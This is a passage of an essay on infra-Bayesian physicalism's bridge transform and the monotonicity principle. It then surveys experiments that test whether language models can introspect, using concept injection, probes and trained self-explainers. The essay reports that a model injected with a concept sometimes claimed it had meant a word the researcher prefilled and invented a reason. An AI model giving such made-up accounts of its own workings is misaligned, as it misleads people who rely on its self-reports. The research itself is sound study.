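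The theory represents a hypothesis as a joint belief about physics and mathematics. Let Φ be the set of possible physical histories of the universe. Let Γ be the set of all the ways the outputs of programs might turn out, including impossible ones that a reasoner hasn't yet ruled out. In one member of Γ, the program for 7 × 9 gives 63, and in another it gives 42. A hypothesis Θ specifies which pairs of a member of Γ and a member of Φ could occur, and with what probabilities. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, so one may describe atoms and another quantum fields.

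Θ is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. This follows infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel developed earlier, in which an agent chooses the action whose worst expected result across the set is best. Kosoy's example is a sequence whose even digits follow a rule and whose odd digits follow a pattern that the agent has never considered. An ordinary Bayesian has to guess at the odd digits, and may then fail to learn the rule for the even digits too. An infra-Bayesian can learn that rule without specifying probabilities for the odd digits. An agent inside the world always leaves something out of its hypotheses, because it can't hold a complete model of something larger than itself.

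### The bridge transform

The bridge transform determines from a hypothesis which programs the universe runs. It adds a third item to each combination, a set α of members of Γ. These members are the ways mathematics could be that the physical history does not distinguish. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) uses 7 × 9 as an example. If every member of α gives 63, the universe computes 7 × 9 somewhere. If some members give 16 and others 42, nothing physical can depend on the answer, so nobody has entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator or laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

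For a definite mathematical state *y* and physical history *x*, the transform allows the combination (*y*, α, *x*) if

- *y* belongs to α, and
- Θ allows (*y*′, *x*) for every *y*′ in α.

The second condition means that the hypothesis still permits the result if we replace the mathematical state with any other in α and leave the physics unchanged. With probabilities, the condition applies to every way of moving probability between mathematical states within α.

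Suppose a program finds whether a very long list contains an even or an odd number of 1s, and nobody knows the answer. A computer runs the program and lights a lamp if the answer is odd. The hypothesis allows "odd, lamp on" and "even, lamp off". When the lamp is on, α can contain only "odd", because containing both answers would require the hypothesis to allow "even, lamp on", which it doesn't. This universe therefore runs the program. If the computer and lamp are replaced with a rock that warms in the sun whatever the answer is, the hypothesis allows both "odd, warm" and "even, warm". α can then contain both answers, and the program need not be running.

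The result can also be a matter of degree. If the lamp is on 90% of the time when the answer is odd and 20% of the time when it is even, the two patterns overlap by 20% for "on" and 10% for "off", or 30% in total. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the program isn't running is then at most this total overlap.

This test handles the earlier puzzle cases well. A clock on a rock would tick the same way whatever the answer to a sum was. The machine that always outputs 0 and keeps a list of its inputs would have the same list whether or not 3 divided 9, so the list is no reason to count the machine as testing for primes. A machine that performs the division would go through different states if 3 did not divide 9.

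The test works only for a reasoner that is uncertain about the mathematics. In a comment on the theory, Kosoy explains that with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses the transform implies, more or less, that every program is always running, so the answer to "is the universe running 2 + 2?" is always yes. Once a hypothesis includes a mathematical fact, no member of α can contradict it, so the fact counts as physically present everywhere the hypothesis applies. Kosoy and Appel ask whether this makes it subjective which programs run, and suggest that it may not, because an agent that has learned a fact is part of the universe, and the fact is now present in the agent. This is a reasonable answer to whether the universe runs a program *somewhere*, but it doesn't help determine whether one particular rock runs it, because the agent's knowledge determines the answer without any reference to the rock.

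### Why there is no separate bridge rule

An agent in this theory knows its own source code, G. For any history *h* of actions and observations, "what G does after *h*" is a program, so the bridge transform can be used to determine whether the universe runs it. If it does, some copy of the agent has experienced *h*. The agent compares this with what it has observed, and its hypothesis doesn't have to specify where its sensors are. The same definition applies to every hypothesis and every arrangement of hardware, however many layers of software lie between the physics and the program.

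The towel is then no longer a problem, because an exception for black pixels would have to be written into the laws of physics, which would take a long description. Theories about the agent's origins also become meaningful. A hypothesis may contain no copies of the agent, one copy or many, and the agent gives more weight to hypotheses in which it probably exists, because its choices make no difference in the others. AIXI takes its own existence for granted, so the theory of evolution can't gain support by explaining why AIXI exists.

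The claim that no bridge rule is needed deserves some caution. In the lamp example, the hypothesis itself linked "odd" to "lamp on", and the transform only drew out the consequences. Such links partly serve as bridge rules. But they connect physics to mathematics rather than to experience, so a reasoner could in principle establish them by calculating that a chip with a certain design must behave as the program does. For a mind as simple as the one with the toggle, calculation would seem to support both "green is 1.2 volts" and "green is 0.2 volts", and the ambiguity would return. A mind whose program treats green and blue very differently wouldn't have this problem. The theory avoids the type error by assuming from the start that observations are inputs to a program, which a critic of functionalism would not accept.

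Kosoy and Appel note that someone could rewrite their theory for a selfish agent as a Cartesian one with an unusual set of starting probabilities, but the description of those probabilities would have to include the agent's source code. The saving in length therefore depends on the agent already knowing its own code, which lets it find itself without any additional description.

### Choosing what one's own program does

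An agent that is part of the world can't treat its action as an input from outside the world. To evaluate a policy, which gives an action for each possible history, it considers the mathematical states in which G outputs what the policy prescribes. The policy it considers also changes what a copy of the agent in another room does, and what someone predicts by running the agent's code, because both depend on the same mathematical fact. This only makes sense if the agent is uncertain about its future choices, since otherwise supposing that G does something else would contradict what the agent already knows.

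Kosoy and Appel require G to match the policy only after *real* histories, those in which the universe ran G at every earlier step and G did what the history records. If someone creates a copy that falsely remembers pressing a button, the agent doesn't count that copy's next action as part of its policy. Requiring a match after every history would be simpler, but they reject this because it would make the agent responsible for copies started with false memories, and an agent that can't trust its memory can't learn. They call the definition tentative, since they have so far proved only one result that supports it.

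The theory also agrees with the ordinary one where a boundary between agent and environment exists, provided the agent's computer doesn't simulate the agent itself. An agent that simulates itself should expect to experience those simulations.

### More computation is never worse

Several interested readers said the theory's mathematics confused or intimidated them, and some asked for a gentler introduction. The theory also remains incomplete. The 2021 version covers only finite sets and lacks both natural starting probabilities for its hypotheses and a proof that its agents learn faster than Cartesian ones. Faster learning was one reason for developing the theory.

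A year later, Kosoy thought the strongest objection concerned which goals these agents can have. Their goals depend on which programs the universe runs and what those programs output. The bridge transform can establish that a program *is* running, but never that it isn't. In the warm rock example, the transform allows α to contain both answers or just one. Kosoy and Appel want this feature because a closer look at the rock might reveal small-scale processes that do depend on the answer.

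Suppose an agent wants the universe not to run a simulation of someone in agony. It can choose a world that certainly runs the simulation or one in which nothing seems to depend on the simulation. The transform doesn't rule out that the second world runs it too. Since the agent judges each option by the worst case, it treats the two worlds as equally bad, and its aversion doesn't affect its choice. A wish for the simulation to run would affect its choice, because only the first world guarantees that it runs. Kosoy and Appel call the resulting constraint the monotonicity principle: other things being equal, it can never be worse for the universe to run more programs.

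It follows that the destruction of everything the agent cares about is always the worst outcome, that a selfish agent considers its own death the worst thing that can happen to it, and that it never counts an extra copy of itself as a loss, however miserable that copy is. Yet most people can imagine lives and worlds worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel admit that these conclusions are odd. They think the most likely explanation is that people are not perfect physicalists in their sense, but they also consider the possibilities that the theory is wrong, that nobody is ever quite certain death is the end, and that we should accept the principle. They expect that an AI with a person's goals, adjusted to fit the principle, would usually act well by that person's standards, because it would seldom have to choose between destruction and something worse unless much had already gone wrong. This is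 little reassurance, because a mistake would matter most in those cases.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle with a "conservative" bridge transform. Roughly, the transform starts from the largest sets α that the hypothesis permits, so it counts a program as running only if something physical depends on the program's output. The agent can then prefer the world without the simulation. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change and expected it to interfere with learning. Under their transform, a more detailed description of the physics can only narrow the possibilities. Under the conservative one, a description that omits a small chip may imply that the simulation isn't running, and adding the chip may reverse that conclusion.

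## Experiments on whether language models can report their internal states

Kosoy and Appel's agent finds itself in the world by looking for its own source code. Language models don't do that, but they readily answer questions about how they work. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model listed six steps, ending with reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was most likely imitating the many accounts in its training text of how people write.

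People invent such accounts too, but experimenters can change a state inside a language model and check whether its report changes, which they can rarely do with a person.

### Reports that an outsider could make

Comșa and Shanahan count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause it. The story about the poem fails this test, but a report from Gemini Pro 1.0 passes. They told the model that it had a temperature setting, which controls how randomly it chooses its next word. They then ran it at a low temperature and asked it to estimate the setting. The model reasoned that its recent answers had been consistent and unsurprising, and concluded that its temperature was low. Because the temperature had shaped the text from which the model drew this conclusion, Comșa and Shanahan accept the report as a minimal case of introspection, presumably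 without conscious experience.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that anyone who read the text could have drawn the same conclusion. A man can learn from a thermometer that he has a fever, but that isn't introspection. They therefore require that a system learn about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same computation or less. They had four models write sentences at various sampling temperatures and say whether the setting was high or low. Whatever the setting, the models nearly always answered "high" when asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one. Other models that read the sentences guessed as well as the models that wrote them, and none did better than chance.

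A fair test of introspection has to compare a model with a similar model, because similar models tend to give similar answers. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) asked 21 open models which of two sentences was better English. They compared each model's answers with the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences, which show which one it is more likely to write. If models could introspect on this knowledge, each model's answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a near-twin, such as a model of the same design trained from a different random start. The researchers found no such advantage.

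Even a task built from a model's activations may not require access to them. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models learned from examples to predict labels computed from their own activations. A simple classifier given only the input words predicted some of these labels at least as well as the models did. When Singh and colleagues computed other labels that were unrelated to the text's meaning, the models were barely more accurate than if they had always guessed the more common label.

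### Adding a concept to the activations

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a report to show introspective awareness:

- It is accurate.
- It is grounded, so that a different internal state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a transformer only because it learned to say so in training is right, but its report isn't grounded.
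- The state influences the report inside the model, and not through text that the model has already written. The temperature estimate fails this condition.
- The report comes from a representation of the state, and is not just the state turned into words.

To explain the last condition, Lindsey describes experimenters stimulating a model's neurons so that it tends to write "love". If they ask what it is thinking about, it may begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because of the stimulation. The sentence is true, but nothing in the model registered the state before it wrote the word.

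Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested several of the company's Claude models by a method called concept injection:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record the activations in one layer just before it answers.
2. Subtract the average activations for the same prompt with other words. The remaining list of numbers is the concept vector for bread.
3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
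4. While the model reads the question and writes its answer, add the concept vector to the activations in that layer, multiplied by a chosen strength. On control trials, add nothing.

Suppose a layer had only three activations, which were 5, 1 and 2 for the word "bread" and averaged 2, 1 and 3 for other words. The concept vector would be the difference, 3, 0 and −1, and injecting it at strength 2 would add 6, 0 and −2 to the layer's activations. The injection doesn't change the text the model reads.

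The question is a yes-or-no question because the vector for bread might push a model to write "bread", but has no obvious tendency to make it write "yes". A trial counted as a success only if the model first said that it detected a thought and only then named the right concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 control trials, none of the publicly released models reported an injection.

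The model failed in several ways. After an injection of "ocean", it denied any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. In another case, it denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its normal state, and then said it had detected a thought after all. It could have inferred this from its own odd sentence. With stronger injections, the model wrote about the injected concept instead of answering the question, and eventually produced garbled text.

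Lindsey checked whether injections simply make a model more likely to say "yes". The same vectors did not increase the number of "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". Random vectors worked less well than concept vectors, and the model reported them on only 9 of 100 trials even at a much higher strength. When the prompt did not explain the set-up and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept.

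Another experiment used prefilled outputs, which are words that a user writes into the model's side of a conversation. The model read a sentence, and Lindsey prefilled its reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. But if he had injected the concept of bread while it read the sentence, it more often said that it had meant the word, and invented a reason. Injecting a different concept, or injecting bread only after the prefilled word, did not have this effect. So the answer depended partly on the model's earlier activations, not only on whether the word fitted the conversation. The model's claim to have meant the word was false, since Lindsey had supplied it, but the effect of the injection is good evidence that the claim was grounded. This effect was strongest at an earlier layer than the one where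 injected thoughts were best detected, which suggests that the two abilities use different mechanisms.

### Asking after the injection has ended

In Lindsey's experiment, the concept vector remained in place while the model answered, but in *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) stopped the injection before questioning the model. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, only while it processed an opening exchange whose wording they had fixed in advance. They then asked it whether anyone had injected a concept. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has read and uses them when it processes later text. The model could find evidence of the injection only in these stored results.

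With a bare question, the probability of a "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one when the question came with a document that explained how a model can use stored results from earlier text and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. Filler text of the same length made little difference to this version of the question.

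The model's answers to the bare question gave a misleading picture of what was happening inside it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the activations of each layer directly into probabilities for the next word. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% a few layers before the end, then dropped sharply in the last two or three.

The model could also often pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. With the most favourable prompt, it identified programming 99.9% of the time and death 89% of the time, but never cats or bread. Its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17. Noise alone would not produce this result, but injecting "death" might leave the model more inclined to talk about death, making "death" its most likely choice even if it detected nothing.

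The results also depended heavily on wording. Asking vaguely whether some concept seemed especially salient gave an accuracy of 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless filler, compared with 50% for guessing. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document about introspection lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Injections also affected answers to some questions unrelated to introspection. For questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of a "yes" shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points. A poor question can therefore produce a low score, and high scores need to be compared with results on other kinds of questions.

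### Evidence carriers and gates

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how an injection leads to a "yes" in Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google. It describes two kinds of features, which are patterns of activity inside the model. Gate features promote the answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. Evidence carriers are features in earlier layers that become more active as an injection gets stronger. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, of which there are hundreds of thousands, but they tend to suppress the same gates. This weakens the default "no", so the model can answer "yes".

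Interventions support this account. When the researchers injected a concept but reset the main gates to their normal activity, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the gates to their activity from injection trials but injected nothing, the model reported an injection on up to 25.1% of trials. Turning off the evidence carriers for one important gate roughly doubled that gate's activity. No small group of carriers had much effect on detection alone, so the evidence seems to come from many weak signals.

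Naming the concept relies mostly on other mechanisms in later layers, and is less surprising than detecting the added pattern. A model may well write "bread" if the pattern for bread is added near the end of its processing. Detection requires the model to respond to a mismatch between the pattern and the rest of the context.

The ability to detect injections appeared late in training. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma3-27B claimed to detect a thought on 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of injection trials, so its answers did not indicate whether a thought had been injected. OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish every stage of training, began to detect injections reliably when trained on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Training to imitate good answers did not help.

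Training as an assistant may also hide the ability, because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. Removing the pattern of activity responsible for refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, and raised false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector to one layer raised detection by about 75 percentage points for concepts outside its training, with no false alarms. The vector probably strengthened an existing mechanism, because it also helped with concepts injected in later layers, and detection still peaked in much the same layers. Rates like Lindsey's 20% should therefore not be taken as a limit on what models can detect.

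### Detecting that something is wrong

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection on up to 53.9% of trials but named the right concept on at most 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then makes up what it is, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do when they explain their choices.

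They also found some evidence of a tendency to say "yes". At the strength and layer where Qwen detected injections well, it said on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and on 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so the tendency doesn't explain the whole effect at that strength and layer. At many other layers, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

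In Lindsey's experiment, only the trials with an injection contained anything unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting any oddity. To test this, Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic, but left its activations unchanged. Two models that had passed the original test, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When given "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

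This is a serious problem for the claim that the models detect *injections*. Whether it is also a problem for the claim that they introspect depends on the definition of introspection. Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model represents its own states as such. They point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations got too large, and its reports would be accurate without any real monitoring. Everything a model does depends on its activations, and nobody thinks a model introspects when it judges whether a film review is positive. On a less demanding definition, a report that something inside the model is odd is still a report about its internal state, even if it doesn't specify the cause.

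### Asking where instead of whether

Researchers can avoid a model's tendency to say "yes" by asking where an injection occurred. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, gave three models ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The models had to answer with a label or "none". Averaged over several kinds of label, they chose the right position on 44% to 66% of injection trials, compared with 10% for a random choice among the positions. They correctly answered "none" on 63% to 89% of trials without an injection. The conditions were favourable because Zou and colleagues had first selected the 300 concepts, and the layers and strengths, that worked best.

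Zou and colleagues traced the answers to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in a text to another. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select which one. When the researchers made these later heads attend to a different word, the model tended to name that word instead. Zou and colleagues reply to Singh and colleagues that detecting an anomaly is a form of introspection, as long as the report depends on the internal change and doesn't simply translate it into an answer.

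Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that locating an injection may be easier than it looks. They injected vectors into one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one they had altered. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the sentence from the model's activations at the point where the model would answer. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

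| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| after 8.4 billion tokens (pieces of text) | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The information was thus available long before the model could report it. Even when the model had random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, so part of the signal comes from the way transformers pass information along. A model could learn to report such a signal without any general ability to inspect its own processing. The final model had also not been trained as an assistant, so locating an injection doesn't require the stage of training that made yes-or-no detection reliable.

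Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, reports a much more negative result for eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered part of each model's processing while it worked on ordinary test questions, then asked the model whether anything had changed. Given one altered and one unaltered run picked at random, the models' reports ranked them correctly 50.07% of the time, which is no better than chance. Yet in the two models with the most carefully adjusted interventions, a linear probe detected the alteration with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A model trained for the task classified all 200 test runs correctly. One model without this training always gave the same answer but was less confident in it after an alteration, so some information about the alteration affected its stated confidence but not its answer.

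Model size alone can't explain why these results differ from those of Zou and colleagues, whose smallest model had 4 billion parameters. Their careful choice of concepts and settings and their asking for a position probably both matter. Ferrara leaves the question open for larger models and for models whose weights are not public.

### Training models to explain themselves

If a model has information about its internal states but doesn't use it in its answers, training might teach it to. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict features of their own responses, such as the second character. A model trained this way predicted these features more accurately than a second model trained on the same facts about the first, but it failed when the response was long. This might be because the model makes its prediction by internally computing the start of its response. It would then be using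 its own machinery without representing anything about that machinery.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe what happens inside Llama-3.1-8B. The main task was to say what kind of text activates a given feature. For a feature that responds to Tokyo, NYC and Paris, a good answer is "city names". Each model received the feature as though it were a word in its prompt, and learned from descriptions from existing interpretability methods. The table gives scores out of 100 for new features of the same kind, and for whole activation patterns, which the models were not trained on. The two columns use different measures.

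| Model that explains Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Whole patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |

Li and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B explained itself better than a model nearly nine times its size could explain it. They found a similar advantage when models predicted how an output would change if some activations were replaced or a hint was removed from a question. They call this advantage privileged access. But a closely related model did just as well, and the larger model improved a great deal when Li and colleagues first learned a linear map from the smaller model's activations to the larger model's. Much of the advantage seems to come from already using the same format for activations, which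 another model can share or learn. The trained model is also no longer quite the one it describes, since Li and colleagues trained a copy to do the explaining and left the original unchanged.

Other trained explainers can also give good answers for the wrong reasons. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from the text alone. A natural language autoencoder uses one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that preserve information, but *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the descriptions still contain false claims about the text, and that further training doesn't make these rarer. Reports that a model learns to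 make about itself have a similar weakness. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) notes that they may rely on signals that merely accompany the state being reported. Training on direct interventions reduces this problem because it separates the state from the signals that usually accompany it.

### Between words and voltages

A successful injection trial links an activation pattern to some words. The experimenters chose the pattern, named it after the prompt they derived it from, and explained to the model what an "injected thought" would be. It is therefore the experimenters who can match the pattern to a word such as "bread". The model does not have to form a bridge hypothesis to answer correctly.

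A correct answer also doesn't show what hardware the model is running on, because an activation is a number in a program that could run on many kinds of chip. A model may detect a change without identifying what kind it is. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues wrongly told Qwen that they had retrained its weights, it detected injections about as well as when they described the method correctly.

Lindsey's experiments could verify only that Claude had detected something and named the injected concept. Claude sometimes also described the injected thought as intense or intrusive, but Lindsey does not claim to show that it has experiences. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tested whether models would report pain when patterns for it were injected. The patterns changed the models' behaviour and were still detectable at the point where the answer formed, but the models did not report pain more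 often than in matched control conditions, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. With training, they could learn to name the state without error. Their failure to report pain before this training is weak evidence that they felt nothing, since they also fail to report many other states that a probe can detect. Their perfect reports afterwards are no better evidence that they felt pain, because similar training could presumably teach a model to say "pain" whenever someone injects the pattern for bread.
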